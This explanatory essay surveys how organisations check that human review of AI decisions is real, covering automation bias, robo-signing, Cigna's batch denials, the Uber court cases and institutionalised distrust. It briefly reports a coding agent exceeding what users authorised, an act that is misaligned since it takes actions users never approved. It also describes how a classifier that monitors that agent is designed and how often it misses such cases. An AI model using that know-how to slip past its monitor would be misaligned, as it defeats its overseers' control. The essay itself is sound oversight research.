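# How organisations check that human review of AI is really happening: sampling audits, four-eyes review and institutionalised distrust

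## Human review of AI decisions and why reviewers fail

In human review of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system decides, recommends or writes, and has the authority to change or stop it. Insurers, hospitals and employers rely on this review where a wrong decision could harm someone, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk.

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system that reads each claim, with its photographs, invoices and policy documents, and recommends paying or refusing it. A claims officer opens the file, sees the recommendation, and approves or rejects it. If the AI has misread an invoice or overlooked a clause in the policy, the officer has to catch the mistake. An officer who handles 150 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has three minutes for each.

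### Where the reviewer stands

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy that sorts oversight by how far the person is from the decision. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, as the claims officer does. Someone "on the loop" monitors a running system and steps in on exceptions. For example, the insurer might let the AI pay small claims by itself and send the officer alerts. A manager who sets the system's objectives and reads its monthly error figures is "over the loop". An auditor can also reopen individual files afterwards and may recover the money, but cannot stop the payment.

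The officer can see a misread invoice but not that the system has begun to refuse claims from one region twice as often as before. The manager can see the regional pattern but never sees the invoice. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue for several layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, developers in the systemic layer monitor performance across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts.

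The same group's working definition describes human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so an officer's initials on every file do not count as effective oversight unless fewer bad decisions get through.

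### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively.

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The officer needs a reject button that works and colleagues who act on it. Sterz and colleagues give the name "pseudo-options" to controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button.
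- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. For the officer that means the full file, the policy terms, some idea of what the AI tends to get wrong, and knowledge of what happens after a rejection.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
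- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no competing interest outweighs that wish.

The first three conditions together are enough for moral responsibility, so the group equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An insurer therefore cannot fairly blame an officer who had half the documents and no time to read them. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

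Sterz and colleagues leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. As a result, the conditions do not work as a test. An insurer can confirm that the reject button works, but it has no comparable way to inspect an officer's attention or motives.

### Why reviewers fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when a person adopts a wrong recommendation. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works reliably, so laziness is a poor explanation for these errors. A long run without bad consequences then leads to what psychologists call "learned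 carelessness".

Researchers can isolate the effect of AI advice by asking people for a judgement before and after they see the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but they replaced correct estimates with wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine had found rates between 6% and 11%.

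The weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates towards advice they receive. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*), which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it entirely. An officer who values a repair at €1,000, sees the AI's figure of €2,000 and settles on €1,500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Compromising like this can be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves on either. But the claims officer sees the recommendation as soon as the file opens, so may have no initial estimate to average with it.

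The damage is much larger when the advice is wrong more often. In an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Few organisations would knowingly deploy a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how often they receive it.

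Lack of time plausibly makes this worse, but the evidence is mixed. Some experiments found that people rely on automation more when hurried, and others found that they rely on it less. In the pathology experiment, half of the estimates had a time limit. Rosbach and colleagues found that the limit did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their final answers were further from the truth.

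Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and a good AI system makes them rarer. If the insurer's AI is wrong on 2% of claims, the officer sees three errors a day among 147 sound recommendations. Psychologists have studied this problem in visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners perform. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

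Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets became rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell a target from a non-target, showed no reliable change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts. The effect was also stronger where people learned after every image whether they had been right, and claims officers seldom get such feedback. None of the studies involved reviewing an AI's recommendations, so applying the findings from baggage screening to claims review is an inference.

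Adding reviewers does not automatically stop rare cases from being missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven of them did no better. If each person recognises a cancerous cell with probability *p*, a majority of three independent people recognises it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is smaller than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

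Reviewing AI output may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that human operators get less practice as an automated system does more, which leaves them less able to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and no longer drafts any.

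Researchers disagree about how fast using AI erodes skill, and whether it erodes experts' skill at all. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported that after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the objections to this study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not clearly fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and found no loss of skill after it was withdrawn. But the experienced doctors went through all three phases in roughly a year,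 which may be too short for a skill to fade.

The effect of taking the tool away is easier to see among non-experts. In randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), participants worked on fractions with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. These participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

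Finally, organisations often reward reviewers for agreeing with the AI or make agreeing easier than disagreeing. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. A rule that the officer must file a report after each rejection also encourages agreement, since an officer who expects to have trouble justifying an override may not make it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Incentives can also improve detection, within limits. In the visual-search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others helped people find the rare ones, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

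### The heart-sound study

Most of these experiments concern single wrong recommendations, but organisations also count on reviewers to notice when a whole system starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do. The researchers randomly divided 48 participants into two groups and asked them each to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system had broken.

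One group saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other group had to answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Answering first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a popular remedy for automation bias. The theory is that people who have already formed a view will treat the AI's answer as one more piece of evidence.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants agreed with a wrong recommendation on about 42% of that block's recordings. The recordings had not become harder, because the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI's stayed about as accurate throughout. In the first block, when the AI was good, participants did worse than the AI. From the second block on, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people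 working without it.

Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Forming a view first did not help. In the last block, the group that did so scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer at the start. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system came to doubt themselves. Their confidence in their own first answers fell, although those answers were no worse than before. Earlier work had found the technique partly effective against anchoring on a machine's answer, and it may help to preserve skill. But given this result, an insurer cannot assume that adding a "your view first" box to the claims screen will be enough.

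The study has limits. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students. Participants worked in a quiet room on one isolated task, without a patient to examine. The AI failed faster and more completely than most systems do in practice, and every participant met the blocks in the same order. The mismatched pictures also make it impossible to say how much of the last drop came from the wrong advice alone. However, some of the artificial conditions may have helped participants perform better than they would in practice. They had no other work waiting, and a complete failure should be easier to notice than a gradual decline.

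In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, Neely (2026) doubts that a claims assessor who approves an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is a guess, but the insurer would find it hard to disprove. Its log holds 150 entries a day, each with the officer's name and a time. If the AI is wrong three times and an officer reads every file and catches every error, that officer's log will differ by three lines from the log of a colleague who approves everything unread. The colleague's work is nominal review, which is recorded as done but could not have caught an error, and on most days nobody would notice the difference.

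## Review that is recorded but not done

A log entry can be worthless because the officer approves everything unread, but other failures leave the same name, time and "approved" in the log. The insurer needs to know which failure it has, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four kinds of nominal review

The officer may have clicked without opening the file, or spent only twenty seconds on an invoice, six photographs and a twelve-page policy. The officer may have read the file properly but looked only for reasons to agree with an opinion that the AI or a senior colleague had already given. Or the officer may have found the mistake but been unable to do anything about it, because the only button on the screen was "confirm".

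A review was nominal if the insurer would still have paid had the AI made a plain mistake in that file, meaning one that a competent person with enough time would see. An officer who would have stopped a plain mistake but missed a skilful forgery did a real review of an error that was hard to detect. In practice this is a matter of degree, since a hurried officer will stop some plain mistakes and pass others.

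Warnings and penalties may work on an officer who skips files, but they cannot help one who has twenty seconds for each file and needs fewer of them. An officer who only confirms the earlier opinion may do better without seeing it, although the heart-sound study gives reason to doubt this. One who lacks the power to reject needs a reject button. Officers who make honest misses need training, better information or a specialist's opinion. An insurer that punishes honest misses as neglect will teach its officers to reject anything doubtful.

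Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. The term covers reviewers who lack time or authority, but not those who have both and still click through without judging for themselves.

### Foreclosure affidavits

Nominal review is older than AI. To foreclose on homes through the courts, US mortgage companies filed affidavits in which an employee swore to have personal knowledge of the facts. In June 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, of the mortgage company GMAC, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to depositions collected by ProPublica, neither he nor his team verified the information, and he signed without the notary whose presence the courts required. The ABA Journal calculated that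 at 10,000 a month he had about a minute and a half for each document. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states.

The practice became known as "robo-signing". The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* also names J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the companies whose staff gave depositions. A Chase employee testified that she had no knowledge of her own about the documents, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

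More time would not have fixed all of these reviews. Peter Ticktin, a lawyer defending 3,000 homeowners, gathered 150 depositions from bank employees who had signed without reading. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Robo-signers’ were no experts*, some could not define "affidavit" and many barely knew what a mortgage was. Such a person could spend an hour on each file and still miss a plain mistake. Several also said they had known they were lying when they signed, so the depositions show deliberate omission as well as inability.

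### Cigna's claim denials

Many US states require one of the insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna met this requirement for some routine tests. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of conditions for which Cigna accepted the test. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to sign fifty refusals.

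Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at the average speed, but more than three years at three minutes a claim, the time available to the claims officer in the earlier example.

The doctors signed in batches, so the 1.2 seconds do not measure how long anyone looked at a particular claim. Accounts from people who worked there are stronger evidence. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, and Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

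In its first reply, which ProPublica printed, Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said the process uses simple code-matching software, not AI, and runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that a doctor's office can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna has also contested several lawsuits over the process (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*).

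Most of this reply concerns how much harm the refusals did. If the codes settle the matter, one could reasonably argue that no doctor is needed and the law requires too much, but then the doctor's signature on the refusal letter is misleading. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

The case that opens ProPublica's article also shows how hard it is to classify a review from its paperwork. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find one. This doctor gave a reason specific to the patient, so someone had probably looked at the file. It is unclear from the letter whether the doctor was confirming a colleague's decision or had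 made an honest mistake. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

### What the Amsterdam court examined

Courts have had to decide whether a company's human review was real. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators' guidance adds that a symbolic human step does not count. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

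Four drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

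In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023). Worker Info Exchange brought the case on the drivers' behalf, but Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, describes the ruling the same way.

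Uber did not make clear to the appeal judges what qualifications and knowledge its employees in Kraków had. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber failed to explain how those employees had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes in its summary of the court's reasoning that the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

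Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court found this made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened, and the driver lost on that point. An interview is good evidence of human review because it can bring in facts the software didn't have. But it is not conclusive, since the interviewer may have already decided.

The court found that Uber had not shown what the Kraków employees did with the files, but it did not find that they had ignored them. The employees may have skipped the work, hurried it, confirmed the software's suggestion, or investigated carefully and left no record. Which of these happened made no difference to the drivers, and Uber lost under Article 22 regardless.

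In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over account closures in which it found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The fine covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human review, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber also denies ever having automated a permanent closure.

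### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

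The 93% approval rate alone does not prove this. Suppose Claude Code makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them are dangerous. A developer who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% and makes no mistakes. If only ten are dangerous, a developer who approves all ten but refuses 70 harmless requests, because they prefer to do things another way, also approves 93%. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point about outputs that reviewers approve unchanged, which may reflect a good model or a ceremonial review. The override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, has the same weakness when nobody knows how many outputs were wrong.

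Anthropic later published better evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate had risen to 97% by August 2026, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. They were evidently able to say no, though the comparison is loose because a developer can dislike a safe plan.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The danger was plain, so few of the approvals can have come from failing to spot a subtle error. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore explains part of the problem, but more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session.

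The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the permission requests with its own product.

That product is auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, handles most approvals. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, since developers can inspect and undo the edits. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands, before they happen. It sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the human makes the decisions again.

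In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

The classifier did less well on real incidents. In an earlier test on 52 cases where Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, it missed 17%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans, but still advised developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

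### Why skipping can be reasonable

Many users had openly stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Employees often have more to gain from skipping a review than from doing it. Let *e* be the chance that a file contains an error, *c* the chance that careful reading catches it, and *H* the cost to the company of missing it. Reading the file is then worth *e* × *c* × *H* to the company. If 2% of claims contain an error, careful reading catches 80% of those errors, and each missed error costs €2,000, then reading a claim is worth €32. Three minutes of an officer's time at €40 an hour cost €2, so the company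 wants the officer to read it.

The officer does not lose €2,000 when an error gets through. If *d* is the chance that someone traces the error back to the officer, and *L* is what that would cost the officer personally, then reading the file is worth only *e* × *c* × *d* × *L* to the officer. With a 5% chance of being found out and a reprimand that the officer would pay €500 to avoid, reading is worth 40 cents. An officer who values three minutes of effort at the €2 they earn in that time will not read the file unless they have another reason to, such as professional pride or concern for the customer. Many people do have such reasons, which this calculation leaves out.

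A heavier workload discourages reading, because each minute spent on one file leaves less time for the next. A low error rate makes *e* smaller. Lack of feedback keeps *d* small and also hides the problem from the officer, who hears nothing whether an approval was right or wrong. The same motives can lead a nurse to skip a required double check of a drug, or a programmer to merge code that nobody has read.

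Cigna's own incentives pointed the same way. It sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had cleared, and expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Muney said manual review would mean hiring many more doctors. When an insurer wrongly refuses a small claim, the patient bears most of the loss, so *H* is small for the company as well.

Penalties do not fully explain this. Developers approve nearly every request, even though a destructive command could wipe out their own work. When almost every request is harmless and each one interrupts the job, the risk of a loss may seem too small to justify stopping to check.

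### Who takes the blame

Critics say organisations keep reviewers who cannot realistically catch errors so that there is someone to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears the responsibility for a system's failure despite having little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The foreclosure scandal lends the charge some support. Ticktin said that the mortgage companies had hired people who would never question authority, and Stephan, rather than whoever set his workload, became known as "the robo-signer".

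Blaming such a person is unfair under the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. It is also ineffective, because a successor given 10,000 documents a month will not read them either.

Even so, investigators can question a person whose name is on a document. Stephan had signed the affidavits, so lawyers could make him explain under oath how he had done it. His answers led his employer to stop evictions. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, then used the admission to pursue the company, as National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's Robo-Signer* reports. In the Uber case, by contrast, the court could not establish what the reviewers knew about the work.

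The practice continued after it was exposed. In 2011 Reuters identified at least six people who in recent months had each signed thousands of mortgage assignments, the documents that record who owns a loan. All six had already been identified in depositions, court testimony or rulings as people who signed foreclosure documents without reading them.

The strength of the reply therefore depends on who is named. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone who is responsible for the safety of the whole system, and setting a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions. At the insurer, the manager who set the target of 150 files a day would answer for whether the claims officer had time to read them, while the officer would still answer for skipping a file when there was time to read it.

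## Institutionalised distrust: designing for reviewers who will err

Institutionalised distrust means designing an institution on the assumption that the people in its roles may be incompetent or badly motivated. At an insurer, this applies to the claims officers, the manager responsible for their workload and the auditor who checks the manager. Any of them can be careless or earn a bonus for speed. An insurer that works this way arranges the work so that a skipped file does less damage and somebody is likely to find it, rather than relying on officers never to skip one.

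### Where the idea comes from

The idea of institutionalised distrust began in political theory. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He thought this was a sound rule for designing governments, even though it was false as a description of people. Brennan (2000) quotes the maxim in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem* when discussing who guards the guardians.

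Braithwaite (1998) added a reason why people who like and trust one another should want such rules. Distrust between colleagues makes a workplace unpleasant, but the more people trust, the more chances others have to betray them. Braithwaite's answer was to build distrust deep into institutions, so that people can trust each other more safely from day to day. For example, having twelve jurors instead of one protects the defendant against a corrupt juror without anyone having to accuse a particular juror. In the claims office, if all officers' files are subject to the same random audits, the manager has less reason to watch any one of them closely.

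In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) argued that democracies produce a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust, for example through elections, independent courts and the division of powers. He added that this works best when the distrust is kept in reserve, as insurance used only after a serious breach.

That condition is hard to meet in AI oversight. Citizens can usually tell when a minister has been caught taking bribes, but nominal review leaves a log that looks normal. An insurer that checks its officers only after a visible breach may wait for years, so it needs some routine checking even when nothing seems wrong.

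### Laux's argument

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to people who oversee AI. The argument has four steps.

1. Human overseers are fallible. Some accept an AI's wrong advice, and others reject advice that is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.
2. They fail for two kinds of reason. Some lack competence, meaning the skill, training or mental capacity that the task requires. Others have bad incentives, such as too little time, boredom, or money to be made by approving.
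3. Designers of institutions can plan for both kinds of failure, as the founders of democracies did for rulers.
4. People who trust an institution designed in this way have better grounds for their trust.

The last step depends on the distinction between people's trust in an institution and its trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves that trust. A government or company can't order people to trust it, but it can try to be trustworthy. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. If that human is ineffective, the trust is misplaced and may harm the people who hold it.

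The second step overlooks whether reviewers have the power to reject a decision. An officer whose screen has no reject button will fail even if skilled and eager to do well. Counting lack of time as a bad incentive is also awkward, because the remedy is more time, not a better reward. The third step assumes, perhaps wrongly, that mechanisms designed for parliaments and courts will also work on someone who handles 150 files a day.

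### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Much of the support for the first step comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress that officials are free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

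A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to evade because, read literally, it exempts any decision that includes a human step. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to read the rule that way for Uber. Freedom to disagree with an algorithm helps only if people know when to disagree, and Green found that they usually do not. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk-assessment software, frequently to detain people it had recommended for release. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

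Two common remedies did little better. Explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it well and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who used a risk score to screen reports of child neglect overrode many of its errors. Counting good and bad overrides can also understate a reviewer's value. Suppose an officer overrides the AI ten times. Three overrides each prevent a €2,000 mistake, and the other seven each delay a sound claim at a cost of €100. Most of the overrides are wrong, but together they save €5,300.

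Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight does harm of its own. It makes people comfortable with algorithms they would otherwise reject, and it shifts blame to their operators. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Because the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

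Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a report showing that the decision should involve an algorithm and that the proposed human oversight works. The evidence would come from experiments in which people work with the algorithm. Developers would first test members of the public, who are cheap to recruit and can reveal basic problems, and then the officials who will do the job. An elected body or the public would have to approve the report. If the agency went ahead, it would keep monitoring, since judges have been known to change how they use risk scores over time. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

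An insurer could run such a test by giving officers files with known errors, under normal time pressure, and comparing the results with the AI's results alone. If as many errors get through with the officers as without them, the insurer cannot offer their review as a safeguard.

Green and Laux draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Green argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction by humans, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He adds that more effective oversight might make it harder to get rid of an algorithm that is unjust when it works as intended. Laux adopts the demand for evidence but wants to keep the overseers, because he sees human control of the technology as the essence of oversight. The disagreement matters most when reviewers fail the test, because Green would then question whether to use the algorithm, while Laux would first look for a better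 way to organise the reviewers.

### First-degree and second-degree overseers

Laux sorts overseers by whether they can affect a decision as it is made. A first-degree overseer, such as the claims officer, has "counterfactual influence", meaning they can change the initial decision. A second-degree overseer can only correct the decision afterwards, like an auditor who reopens a paid claim or a colleague who hears an appeal. At Meta, moderators who decide whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, while the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is second-degree. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had taken down.

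The line is harder to draw when the AI decides alone. Suppose the insurer lets the AI refuse any claim whose fraud score is above 0.9. Whoever chose 0.9 affects thousands of decisions without seeing any of the claims. Laux would decide case by case whether to assign oversight duties to developers, and would be most inclined to do so when a system keeps changing after release and its users can no longer oversee it effectively.

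Overseers of either degree can fail through incompetence or bad incentives, which gives four areas of concern. The examples here are from the claims office.

| | Claims officers (first-degree) | Auditors (second-degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | An officer does not know which invoices the AI tends to misread. | An auditor lacks the statistics to see that refusals in one region have doubled. |
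| Wrong incentives | An officer has to clear 150 files a day. | An outside audit firm wants the insurer to hire it again. |

Auditors may also be more prone to automation bias than officers. In experiments, laypeople followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, but the effect weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Laux infers from this that an untrained auditor choosing between the AI and another human may lean towards the AI. An auditor faces this choice in every file where an officer overrode the AI. If the auditor wrongly records these overrides as mistakes, the officer will learn to stop overriding the AI. The experiments did not involve auditing, so an insurer would have to check whether its own auditors behave this way.

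### Six principles in the claims office

Sztompka listed at least twelve features of democracy that institutionalise distrust, and Laux condenses them into six principles for AI oversight.

Justification requires people with authority to show that they are fit to use it. Laux takes Green's demand for evidence as the model, so the insurer would test its officers and auditors before relying on them, and test how targets and bonuses affect their work. This addresses all four areas of concern. Justification is easiest where people agree on the right answer, such as whether an invoice is for €1,400. People can reasonably disagree about whether to refuse a claimant who reported the damage late because she was in hospital, and Laux warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about such questions.

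Periodical mandates are fixed terms, like those of elected politicians. In Laux's scheme they apply only to second-degree overseers and address their incentives. The insurer might hire an audit firm on a non-renewable three-year contract, so that the firm gains nothing by being lenient. *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) describes organisations that rotate their own staff to break up groups whose members cover for one another. The insurer could likewise change which officers work together.

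The principle of collective decisions requires several people to decide, so that one dishonest or lazy person cannot let a bad decision through alone. The insurer might require a second officer to approve any refusal above €10,000. Laux expects collective decisions to improve the incentives of both officers and auditors. The effect on competence is less certain, because groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them out. Laux also doubts that two people would gain much from pooling their judgements.

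The next principle, limited competence of institutions, is a version of the separation of powers. "Competence" here is the legal term for the extent of a body's powers. The insurer would not let the claims department choose which of its files the auditors see, or let the auditors decide appeals against their own findings. The principle mainly addresses auditors' incentives.

Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could improve their skills, and points to Airbus and Boeing, which developed rival approaches to cockpit automation. The comparison is weak because an airline wants an aircraft that does not crash, while an insurer may prefer an auditor who finds nothing. Shapiro gives an example from the bond market, where companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and ratings became open to negotiation. Competition would improve audits more if someone other than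 the insurer's claims department chose and paid the auditor.

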